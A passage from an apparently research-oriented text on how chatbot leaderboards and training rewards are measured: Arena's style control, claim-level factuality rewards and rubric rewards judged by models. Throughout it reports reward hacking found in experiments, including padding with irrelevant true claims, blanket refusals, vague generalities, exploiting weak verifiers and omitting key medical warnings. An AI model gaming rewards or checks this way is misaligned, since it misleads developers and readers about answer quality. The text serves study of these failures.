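On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The leaderboard fits a strength β to each model so that differences in strength predict the votes, using the Bradley–Terry formula described earlier for reward models.

In August 2024 the research group behind the leaderboard added style to the formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the adjusted version, which amounts to

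P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Each z compares the two answers on one feature: length in tokens, or the number of lists, headers or bold passages. For a feature f it starts as

z = (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B),

which the group then normalizes so that the four features are on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. An answer of 520 tokens hardly differs from one of 500 (0.02), but one of 40 differs a lot from one of 20 (0.33). The fit estimates the strengths β and the style coefficients γ together, and the leaderboard then ranks models by β alone.

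| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters more than the other style features. If two models are equally strong, a one-unit advantage in normalized length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while a one-unit advantage in each of the three formatting features at once raises it to only 52%.

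The formatting coefficients are two to four times larger when the formula leaves out length, because heavily formatted answers tend to be longer and the formatting terms then pick up part of the effect of length. The length coefficient may likewise pick up part of the effect of something the formula leaves out, such as completeness. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The adjustment may therefore remove some real quality along with the style.

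After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Small models that wrote long, well-formatted answers had apparently been getting more credit than their content deserved.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the effect of tone

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered the leaderboard in second place, but it ranked fifth with style control. The leaderboard's operator, now called Arena, later extended style control to cover emoji and tone, and the model fell further. Grok-3 also dropped, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

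A language model, told to ignore the conversation's topic, sorted answers by tone into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other category except negative.

Controlling for length and formatting removed only part of Llama 4's advantage from presentation, so anyone who read the style-controlled ranking as a measure of substance would still have overrated the model. The same could be true after controlling for tone, because β still reflects anything the formula leaves out, including persuasion through content.

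Tone can also be part of an answer's substance. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them, as Arena suggests. In those cases the user requested a harsh tone, and an adjustment that treats it only as style penalizes the model for following instructions.

This case shows that a list of style features was incomplete. It is also easy to mistake for bias substitution, but every version of the ranking used the same answers and votes and differed only in the analysis, so it doesn't show that Meta responded to style control by training its model to be more cheerful.

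### What has changed since style control became the default

Arena later made the style-controlled ranking the default and still maintained one in 2026. In a public exchange about Arena's data, andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a new Gemini model was missing, and a maintainer added it by hand.

Arena has kept adding terms to the formula. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the votes from these contests had two new biases. Voters favored the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its company had also made the model that wrote the earlier turns of the chat. In May Arena added a term for each bias. As with tone, Arena could correct for these biases only after someone had noticed them and found a way to measure them.

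Arena has also started to rely less on votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt to rank models that carry out tasks. The Alignment Index, added in October, tracks unauthorized actions, false attribution and false claims of having finished work. The last two are problems of content, which no adjustment for style would catch.

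Behavioral signals can also be flawed. One Arena signal measured how well models fixed mistakes that users pointed out. A model could earn credit only after making a mistake, so making more mistakes gave it more chances to score. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026 and fixed another signal in a similar way two weeks later. A policy trained hard on the original version might have learned to make small, easily corrected mistakes.

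### Why adjusted votes are weaker evidence than training

Suppose one model beats another 60% of the time and its answers are one unit longer in normalized length. Subtracting the length term leaves an adjusted win rate of about 54%. If length is not a proxy for quality, that is a reasonable estimate of how often the model would win with answers of equal length. The remaining lead could come from better answers or more persuasive content, and the votes alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

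The formula assumes that style adds the same amount to every comparison, whatever the answers say. But a confident layout may help a false claim more than a true one, and subtracting an average effect would then leave some of that extra help in place. The voters also saw the answers in their original style. They might have weighed the content differently if they had seen neutral rewrites, and an adjustment made after the vote cannot reveal that difference.

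More importantly, the leaderboard adjustment applies to answers that already exist. To train on adjusted votes, developers would fit a reward model with the style terms included, drop those terms and then optimize a policy against the rest. Optimization would favor anything that still raises the score, including features that are rare in today's answers and so have little effect on today's ranking. Lamparth and colleagues' penalty experiment changes the reward in this way and then trains on it, so it is stronger evidence here than the leaderboard, despite its small model and short runs.

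Style control gives developers who want a high rank on the leaderboard some reason to win votes by means other than style, and they can choose which version of a model to submit. Researchers could use Arena's records to help check whether this has affected content. They could take prompts with known answers, find contests between a right answer and a wrong one, and compare how often voters chose the wrong answer before and after style control became the default, with style held constant. A rise would be a warning sign, though not proof, because newer models probably also make mistakes that are harder to spot.

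## Training experiments with claim-level factuality rewards

Researchers have tested claim decomposition more directly than style-normalized rewriting. Several teams have trained a policy with a claim-by-claim score as the reward and examined what it then wrote. In all of these runs the verifier is a program, usually a language model that checks claims against search results or documents. The runs therefore provide much less evidence about how the answers affect readers than about how training changes the answers.

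### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, to answer factual questions at length. VeriScore needed about two minutes to check one answer, too slow for reinforcement learning, so the team built a version that takes less than five seconds. The model first learned to imitate the most precise of its own answers to 3,000 questions. It then went through reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more, with the reward

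r = S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · W.

S is again the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims. The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second term rewards detail. In the third, which the team calls the relevance term, W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the starting model's own answer to the question, and 0 otherwise.

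In an early experiment, rewarding precision and detail was not enough to keep answers on the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the policy replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

The team then trained policies on different combinations of the three terms and tested them on six sets of questions. In the table, the light detail weight is λ = 0.01, the heavy one is λ = 0.1, and μ is 0.1 wherever the reward includes relevance. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's answer to the starting model's.

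| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, light detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Precision, light detail, relevance | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
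| Precision, heavy detail, relevance | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o preferred the starting model's answers because some of the facts in the new ones had little to do with the question. When relevance was also rewarded, precision still rose by 23.1 points and the win rate was above 50%. With the heavy detail weight, the policy made 88% more supported claims than the starting model, and the win rate fell below 50% again. At that weight, going from 29 to 44 supported claims adds only about 0.04 to the reward, so a small incentive was enough to bring the padding back.

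The third row looks like reward bias substitution. A developer adds a detail term to stop the policy from relying on short answers, and the policy shifts to general statements that are easy to get right, which also raises precision. But at the light weight, the eight extra claims add only about 0.002 to the reward. Some of the difference between the second and third rows may be chance variation between runs.

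Reinforcement learning accounted for only part of the gains in precision. The supervised stage alone reached 55.9%, with only 17.5 supported claims per answer. Direct preference optimization, which trains on a fixed set of better and worse answers, then reached 67.8%, about the same as reinforcement learning with the relevance term. But its win rate was only 37.8%, so comparing precision alone would miss the main difference between the two methods.

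### Why true but irrelevant claims pay

A filler claim is one that the evidence supports but that doesn't address the prompt. It raises S/(T + 1) because it adds 1 to both the top and the bottom of a fraction smaller than 1. The size of the increase depends on how well the policy knows the subject. For example, a filler claim raises the score more in an answer about an obscure person, with 10 of 25 claims supported, than in one about a well-known person, with 28 of 40 supported.

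| Filler claims added | Obscure person | Well-known person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

With μ = 0.1, the relevance term is at most 0.1. Six filler claims outweigh it in the answer about the obscure person, while the other answer needs 19. The same relevance check therefore protects well against filler when the policy can already supply most of the facts, but poorly when it can supply few.

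Amatya and colleagues point out that this formula also rewards adding claims at constant precision. If P is precision, S/(T + 1) equals PT/(1 + T), which rises with T, the number of claims. The effect is small for long answers. Doubling the length of the first answer at the same 40% precision raises its reward from 0.385 to 0.392, less than adding a single filler claim would. Filler raises the reward mainly because it is more likely to be supported than the policy's average claim.

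Amatya and colleagues first trained a policy on this reward without the relevance term. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, for example, the policy wrote that it had no information about him, explained that garden designers take climate and soil into account, and named three famous ones. This answer got a factuality score of 0.93, the same as 14 supported claims out of 14 would earn. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the policy described the Shaolin Temple in China and got 0.84.

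### Five methods on a common benchmark

These examples come from an attempt to reproduce five published methods for making models more factual. Besides the one from Meta, the methods are FLAME and FactAlign, which train on answers that an automatic checker has already scored, and KnowRL and FAITH, which train mostly on short questions with known answers. Amatya and colleagues used each method to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested the resulting models on the same prompts. The table gives factual precision on biographies and on general factual requests, before and after a language model removed credit for irrelevant claims.

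| Model | Biographies | After relevance filter | General requests | After relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| Meta's method | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

Hardly any of the methods beat the untrained model by a statistically significant margin. FAITH did on filtered precision for biographies, but only because the biographies it produced were a few words long. Meta's method gained 0.017 on a combined score of precision and recall after filtering, but this gain was no longer significant when the team raised the number of claims required for full recall from 20 to 23.

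Wherever the answers were long, the relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because when two authors checked a sample of 300 claims by hand, they agreed with nearly all of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

Filler appeared in 36% of the biographies by Meta's method, the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers. The others had filler in up to 46% of theirs. On general requests, the number of supported but irrelevant claims per answer rose from about 4.0 before training on Meta's reward to 4.4 afterward, while on biographies it fell from 1.4 to 1.1. The reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer, but this run shows little sign that the policy had learned to exploit this.

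One reason may be that the training was light. The run lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and changed only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Average reward hardly changed, and in the original setting precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general requests, compared with about 20 points on each in Meta's paper. Amatya and colleagues say their result applies only to this amount of training. Meta's own comparison is better evidence of the effect of heavier training.

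Another partial replication suggests that the starting model also matters. *Only Say What You Know* used VeriScore as a reward on four models. Llama 3.1 8B gained 6.4 points on a score combining precision and recall, and Qwen3 14B gained 1.7, while Qwen3 4B and 8B each lost less than a point.

### Refusing to answer

A policy can also avoid false claims by making fewer claims of any kind. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one and gives 1 for a refusal. If the policy has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average. Refusing therefore earns more on average whenever p is below two thirds, which is the case for a small model on most hard questions.

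In four of Amatya and colleagues' five KnowRL runs, the policy ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions. The fifth run, which used an initial supervised stage and a lower learning rate, kept refusals near 0.2%. The same reward can therefore produce opposite results depending on training settings unrelated to factuality.

The model that KnowRL's developers released also refuses often. On 500 short factual questions, training raised its refusal rate from 10% to 93%. Correct answers fell from nine to two, and wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33. Reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because it excludes refusals. The drop in wrong answers helps anyone who would have believed them.

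Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained an older Llama model with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When "I don't know" scored 0, it increasingly gave that answer instead. Under the second rule, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

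FAITH produced one-word answers instead of refusals. The average biography shrank from 274 words to 3, which gave FAITH the highest precision on biographies of any method compared. Answers were already down to three words after the supervised stage, which trained the model on short answers to quiz-like questions, so reinforcement learning did not cause the shortening here.

### Keeping to safe generalities

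A vague answer is harder to spot than a refusal because it can look complete. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used VeriScore as the reward for Qwen3 8B. The share of wrong claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, where another model judges answers to general requests, also fell, from 54.7 to 42.2. The team found that the trained model raised its reward with true but irrelevant information and with "high-level, trivially true statements". In the paper's example, it replaces concrete guidance with a more superficial description.

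Without being instructed to pad, the policy here learned to produce padding similar to what Jiang and colleagues had to write by hand for their fixed tests, because padding increased its reward.

Some teams have tried to discourage vague answers. *InFact* (2025) ranks the correct answers to a question by specificity, gives more reward for the more specific ones, and penalizes any wrong answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a penalty based on information density. Neither approach measures whether the specific facts are the ones the reader needs.

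### Judging the whole answer at once

Chen, Asai and colleagues' own proposal doesn't split answers into claims. A verifier compares the whole answer with retrieved documents, and the reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Adding true filler can't raise this reward because it isn't an average over claims, and each added claim could be wrong.

This reward held up better in training. Across the two tests of long answers, the share of wrong claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, while the AlpacaEval score hardly changed (54.7 before, 53.9 after). In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). The policy had apparently learned to leave out claims it was unsure of. On short questions about obscure facts, it declined to answer 55% of the time and was right more often when it did answer.

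The result depended on how much optimization pressure the team applied. In one comparison, a KL penalty of 0.001 led to overly short, uninformative answers, while a penalty of 0.003 prevented this. The team also stopped runs early to protect general abilities, so we can't tell from this experiment what happens when a developer trains as hard as possible.

This reward penalizes only contradictions, so a claim about nurses in Lyon whom no document mentions would pass. Yet the policy did not fill its biographies with such claims. The evaluation counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it, and the number of claims that failed this test fell from 21.2 to 5.0 per biography. A claim-by-claim version of the same lenient rule rewarded the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict. It could also have been met with invented details, but it led to less relevant true statements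 instead.

This offers only a little reassurance about unverifiable specifics. Most invented details about a real person contradict some document, and the policy can't easily predict which ones won't. It might have learned to predict this in a longer run, or on a topic with few written sources. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a related problem with logic exercises, where a checker given only a failed proof has to give the same reward to an honest mistake as to a bluff.

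Replacing the search with a trained reward model creates another weakness that the policy can exploit. Kang and colleagues found that such models are unreliable on unfamiliar claims, and that rating these claims too high harms the policy more than rating them too low. For example, such a model might overrate a precise detail about an obscure subject.

### What the trained answers leave out

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring omission. For each question, language models listed the key points that a useful answer should contain, and a coverage score measured how many an answer included. An answer scored 0.8 for including all the required points and up to 0.2 more for optional ones. The team trained Qwen3 4B with several rewards. The table shows the results for questions about a document supplied with the prompt, where "supported" means that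 the document supports every factual sentence in the answer.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage of key points | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% | 0.60 | 9.5 |
| Support only | 81% | 0.43 | 4.6 |
| Support, detail, relevance | 71% | 0.55 | 8.9 |
| Support, key points, relevance | 58% | 0.75 | 15.4 |
| Key points only | 25% | 0.85 | 28.4 |

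Training with a reward for support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers became half as long and left out more of what the reader needed. The reward in the third row adapts Meta's three-part reward, replacing precision with an all-or-nothing check. Training with it recovered most of the lost coverage but still left it below the starting model's. Coverage rose above that level only when the reward included the key points.

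Average coverage across four benchmarks fell from 0.459 to 0.334 with the support-only reward, according to the paper. This probably overstates the loss, because one benchmark, biographies written from memory, seems to have a measurement problem. The untrained model scores about 0.39 on it, and every trained version scores below 0.05, even the one rewarded for coverage alone. Without that benchmark, the average falls from 0.48 to 0.43. Average coverage fell more for a second model, an 8-billion-parameter one from DeepSeek, from 0.364 to 0.163 with one of the first two rewards in the table and to 0.223 with the other. The paper's summary and detailed results disagree about which reward produced which score, so it isn't clear which did worse.

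### Omission is not yet persuasion

The coverage score could be the same for a policy that drops half of the key points at random and one that drops mostly the points that count against its conclusion. The first leaves the reader less informed, but the second misleads them. Wang and colleagues didn't separate these cases, though their data would allow it. Experts could mark which key points would change a reader's decision and then compare how often the trained policies leave those out.

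None of the other runs measured misleading omission or implication either. Nobody asked readers what they believed after reading an answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did no human evaluation, citing the cost, and Amatya and colleagues had people check claims one at a time.

The filler in these answers would also do little to persuade readers. The text about garden designers opens with a disclaimer that the policy can't identify Diego Suarez, so no reader would come away with a false belief about him. Some filler could mislead a hurried reader, who might confuse Rangi Te Kanawa with the famous soprano Kiri Te Kanawa because the policy was asked about the first and moved on to the second. But nothing suggests that the policy was learning to persuade anyone.

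A reward made up only of claim checks cannot directly teach persuasion, for the same reason that FActScore alone would not favor MontageLie's reordered stories. Such a reward gives higher scores to claims that are easy to confirm, and the policies learned to write those claims.

The preference for easily confirmed claims could still mislead readers indirectly. In the human check by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so the evidence supported many of the rejected claims. If warnings and exceptions are less well documented than selling points, a policy would lose reward for including them and might learn to leave them out. No one has tested whether this happens.

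### How far a relevance check helps

The best evidence that claim-level rewards can hold up under training is the fourth row of Meta's table. Adding relevance to the reward lowered precision by only 1.6 points compared with rewarding precision alone, and raised the win rate by almost 11 points. A small Llama model was the judge during training, while GPT-4o judged the final answers, so the improvement was not only a result of fitting the training judge. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea sentence by sentence, giving credit only to sentences that were both correct and necessary. Its policy's medical answers beat the starting model's 10.6% of the time when the reward counted only how many required points an answer covered, and 68.0% of the time when the sentence check was added.

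However, relevance is harder to judge than truth. Ryu and colleagues compared several candidate grader models with stronger models and found that they agreed only moderately on which sentences were necessary, but more closely on which were correct. The relevance filter in the reproduction study also made most of its mistakes by removing claims that people considered relevant. Amatya and colleagues repeated their short run with Meta's relevance term added and found no measurable benefit.

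A list of facts that the answer should contain leaves less to a judge's discretion. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, report that rewards based on FActScore consistently improved precision but reduced recall, and that adding such a list gave a better balance. They built the list from the starting model's own answers, sampling eight for each question and keeping the important claims that Wikipedia supported. This method takes little work and applies to any question, but if the starting model never gives a particular warning, that warning can't get onto the list, and training would not correct the omission.

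The relevance term also brings back a risk that claim checking was meant to remove. Its judge compares whole answers and picks the one it prefers, without looking anything up. Wang and colleagues even instructed their judge, "Do not focus on factuality." Without its invented nurses, the misleading answer about Noctavel scores 4/5 on Meta's precision term, the same as an honest answer with four supported claims that include the warning about blood thinners. The judge's preference then decides which answer gets the higher reward. Training will favor the honest answer if the judge detects that the other omits a dangerous interaction, but it will teach the policy to leave the warning out if the judge prefers the more encouraging answer.

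## Training experiments with rubrics and model judges

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a person or a model writes in advance for judging answers to one prompt. A list of facts that an answer should contain is a simple example. Claim decomposition checks only the claims an answer makes, so it can't detect that a warning is missing. A rubric can, because it can include a criterion for that warning.

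### How a rubric becomes a reward

A verifier, usually a language model, reads the answer and marks each criterion as met (g = 1) or not met (g = 0). Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the marks into the reward

R = (Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)) / Σ |w|.

The first sum covers criteria with a positive weight w, which describe what an answer should do. The second covers criteria with a negative weight, which describe what it should avoid. All the weights in their data were positive, so the reward was the share of the available points that an answer earned.

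Suppose a rubric for the Noctavel question gives 5 points for the warning about blood thinners and 4 for comparing the trial result with the dummy pill. It gives 3 points each for listing the ingredients, suggesting a trial period and recommending regular bedtimes, and 2 for plain language. An answer with the warning, the comparison and plain language earns 11 of the 20 points, the same as an answer with everything except the warning and the comparison.

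### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, and one with a strong verifier, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same answers against the same criteria, but training did not use its verdicts.

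Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel models reject.

| Run | Verifier's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
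| Medicine, strong verifier | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong verifier | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In the medical run with the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising, but the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria from physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, the final score was 0.316. Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak verifier no less. Their exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

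The trend in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level, because some criteria flip from unmet to met by chance, and a verifier's mistakes are probably over-represented among those flips. But the rate may have risen partly because real improvements were running out, which left mistakes as a larger share of the new credits. The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers graded by experts, the strong verifier agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so it may sometimes have been right when the panel overruled it.

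A strong judge whose exploitation rate stays flat in one run can still be exploited under heavier training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that with enough training, a policy as small as Llama 3.1 8B found patterns that fooled stronger judges, including GPT-OSS-120B.

The panel is expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising until the end. Developers can use the signal to decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal a bad rubric, because it uses answers written to the rubric as the target.

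### Three kinds of verifier error

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. A language model sorted them into three kinds. The table illustrates all three with one invented criterion, "warns that Noctavel strengthens blood thinners and advises asking a doctor first".

| Verifier's error | Share of cases | Text that might wrongly earn credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Ask your doctor before you start." |
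| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | "Noctavel is not suitable for everyone." |
| Accepts a related point in place of the exact one | 29.4% | "Noctavel can make some medicines less effective, so ask your doctor." |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one. The mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training, so the policies apparently exploited the same kinds of error more often rather than finding new ones. In each example, the policy gets credit for a warning it did not give. Neutral rewriting would not help, because a faithful rewriter has to leave a vague warning vague.

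### A higher rubric score and a worse answer

The result that matters most for neutralized ratings comes from the medical run with the strong verifier. When the panel models compared the trained model's answers with the base model's, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it. The same models judged both times, so the conflict comes from the rubric and not from a verifier's failure to apply it.

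Without the rubric, the judges also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions made this verdict more likely by telling the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The reversal was also milder on HealthBench, where the overall score fell by only 0.24 and the judges without a rubric preferred the base model on 57% of the prompts that produced a clear winner in both comparisons.

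Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require the answer to be free of errors or other unwanted content, carried 8.6%. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

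Answers also became almost three times as long, which may explain much of the fall in factual correctness. When the policy met more presence-based criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false did not change (−0.01). The judges scored answers by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two false claims and a 1 for five or more. An answer with 20 claims and 2 errors would therefore score far higher than one with 50 claims and 5 errors, although 10% of the claims are false in both. More false claims are still bad for the reader, but these numbers are not evidence that the policy was learning to deceive.

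The team offers this explanation cautiously. They found only a correlation between presence-based criteria and worse answers, used only models to judge the trained answers, and did one training run per setting.

### Buying back the points for a missing warning

A later experiment points to the way rubrics add up criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on medical prompts, with three runs per setting. It measured coverage (the ordinary HealthBench rubric score) and appropriateness (the score on separate physician criteria that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly).

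| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With a weighted sum, a policy can miss the decisive point and make up the credit with easy ones, as in the Noctavel example. If a group of criteria counts only when the answer meets all of them, the easy points earn nothing without the hard one. Grouping the criteria this way recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing their wording. A failure clause also voids the whole group if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, so length alone doesn't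 explain the decline.

Before any training, researchers in the same study edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, while naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3. A policy could therefore gain reward overall by dropping the most important advice and adding a term. After grouping, the extra item added nothing, but deleting the recommendation still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points. With rewritten groups and failure clauses, the deletion lowered the reward by 2.2 points.

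None of the repairs brought appropriateness back to the untrained level. Points from different groups still add up, so a policy can make up for failing one group by scoring well in another. The verdicts also depend on the judge. When two judge models compared answers to science prompts without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%.

### Updating the rubric during training

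Another fix is to add criteria as problems appear. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, sample answers from the current policy and an earlier version. A language model compares eight pairs of answers, writes new criteria for differences the rubric misses, and removes duplicates. This adds about eight criteria per prompt before each update. The researchers also prove that the error in a training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding important criteria tightens the bound.

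| Training of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Rubrics updated during training | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Updating the rubrics improved all three scores. But after the adjustment for length, shown in the middle column, the 16-point gain from fixed rubrics disappears, and so does most of the gain from updated rubrics.

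This method misses omissions that both answers share. Under the prompt, the comparing model must base every new criterion on one of the two answers and may not use its own knowledge. If both answers leave out the warning about blood thinners, the model can't add a criterion for it.

Newer proposals change other parts of the process. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a random subset of the criteria at each step, which makes a fixed rubric harder to game but can't add missing criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the policy's errors and gives explicit credit for supporting evidence.

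### Charging for unnecessary sentences

Ryu and colleagues leave the rubric alone and add a precision term. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which the sentences that help to meet it share equally, so three sentences that repeat the same advice get a third each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold. With P as the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and C as the coverage of the rubric, the basic version of the reward is

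2PC / (P + C).

This is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low, so a policy can't make up for padding by covering more criteria. The table compares several rewards on medical prompts. The last two columns show how often GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model to the base model, and how long the answers were.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Wins against base model | Characters |
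|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Absence-based criteria weighted more | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Rubrics updated during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The abstract reports 10.6% for the ordinary coverage reward, but in the results table that figure is for updated rubrics, and coverage alone scored 3.1%. This independent test of Rezaei and colleagues' method therefore found a small benefit.

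The two general criteria in the third row are whether the answer is necessary and whether it is correct. They changed little as two items on a long list. When the team applied them to every sentence and used the harmonic mean, the win rate was 44.0%, even without the credit system. Factual correctness also stayed close to the base model's, at 4.81 on the seven-point scale compared with 4.90. Training on coverage alone lowered it to 3.77.

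For selective answers, however, the precision term makes the policy more dependent on a complete rubric. If no criterion mentions blood thinners, a warning about them earns no credit and counts as unnecessary. For an answer with eight useful sentences out of ten and 60% coverage, adding the warning lowers the reward from 0.69 to 0.66, whereas the coverage reward would stay the same. The grader also has to judge correctness from the prompt and its own background knowledge, so a plausible invented detail could pass if it helps to meet a criterion.

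### When training finds an exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which flaw in a judge a policy will exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N · p · f.

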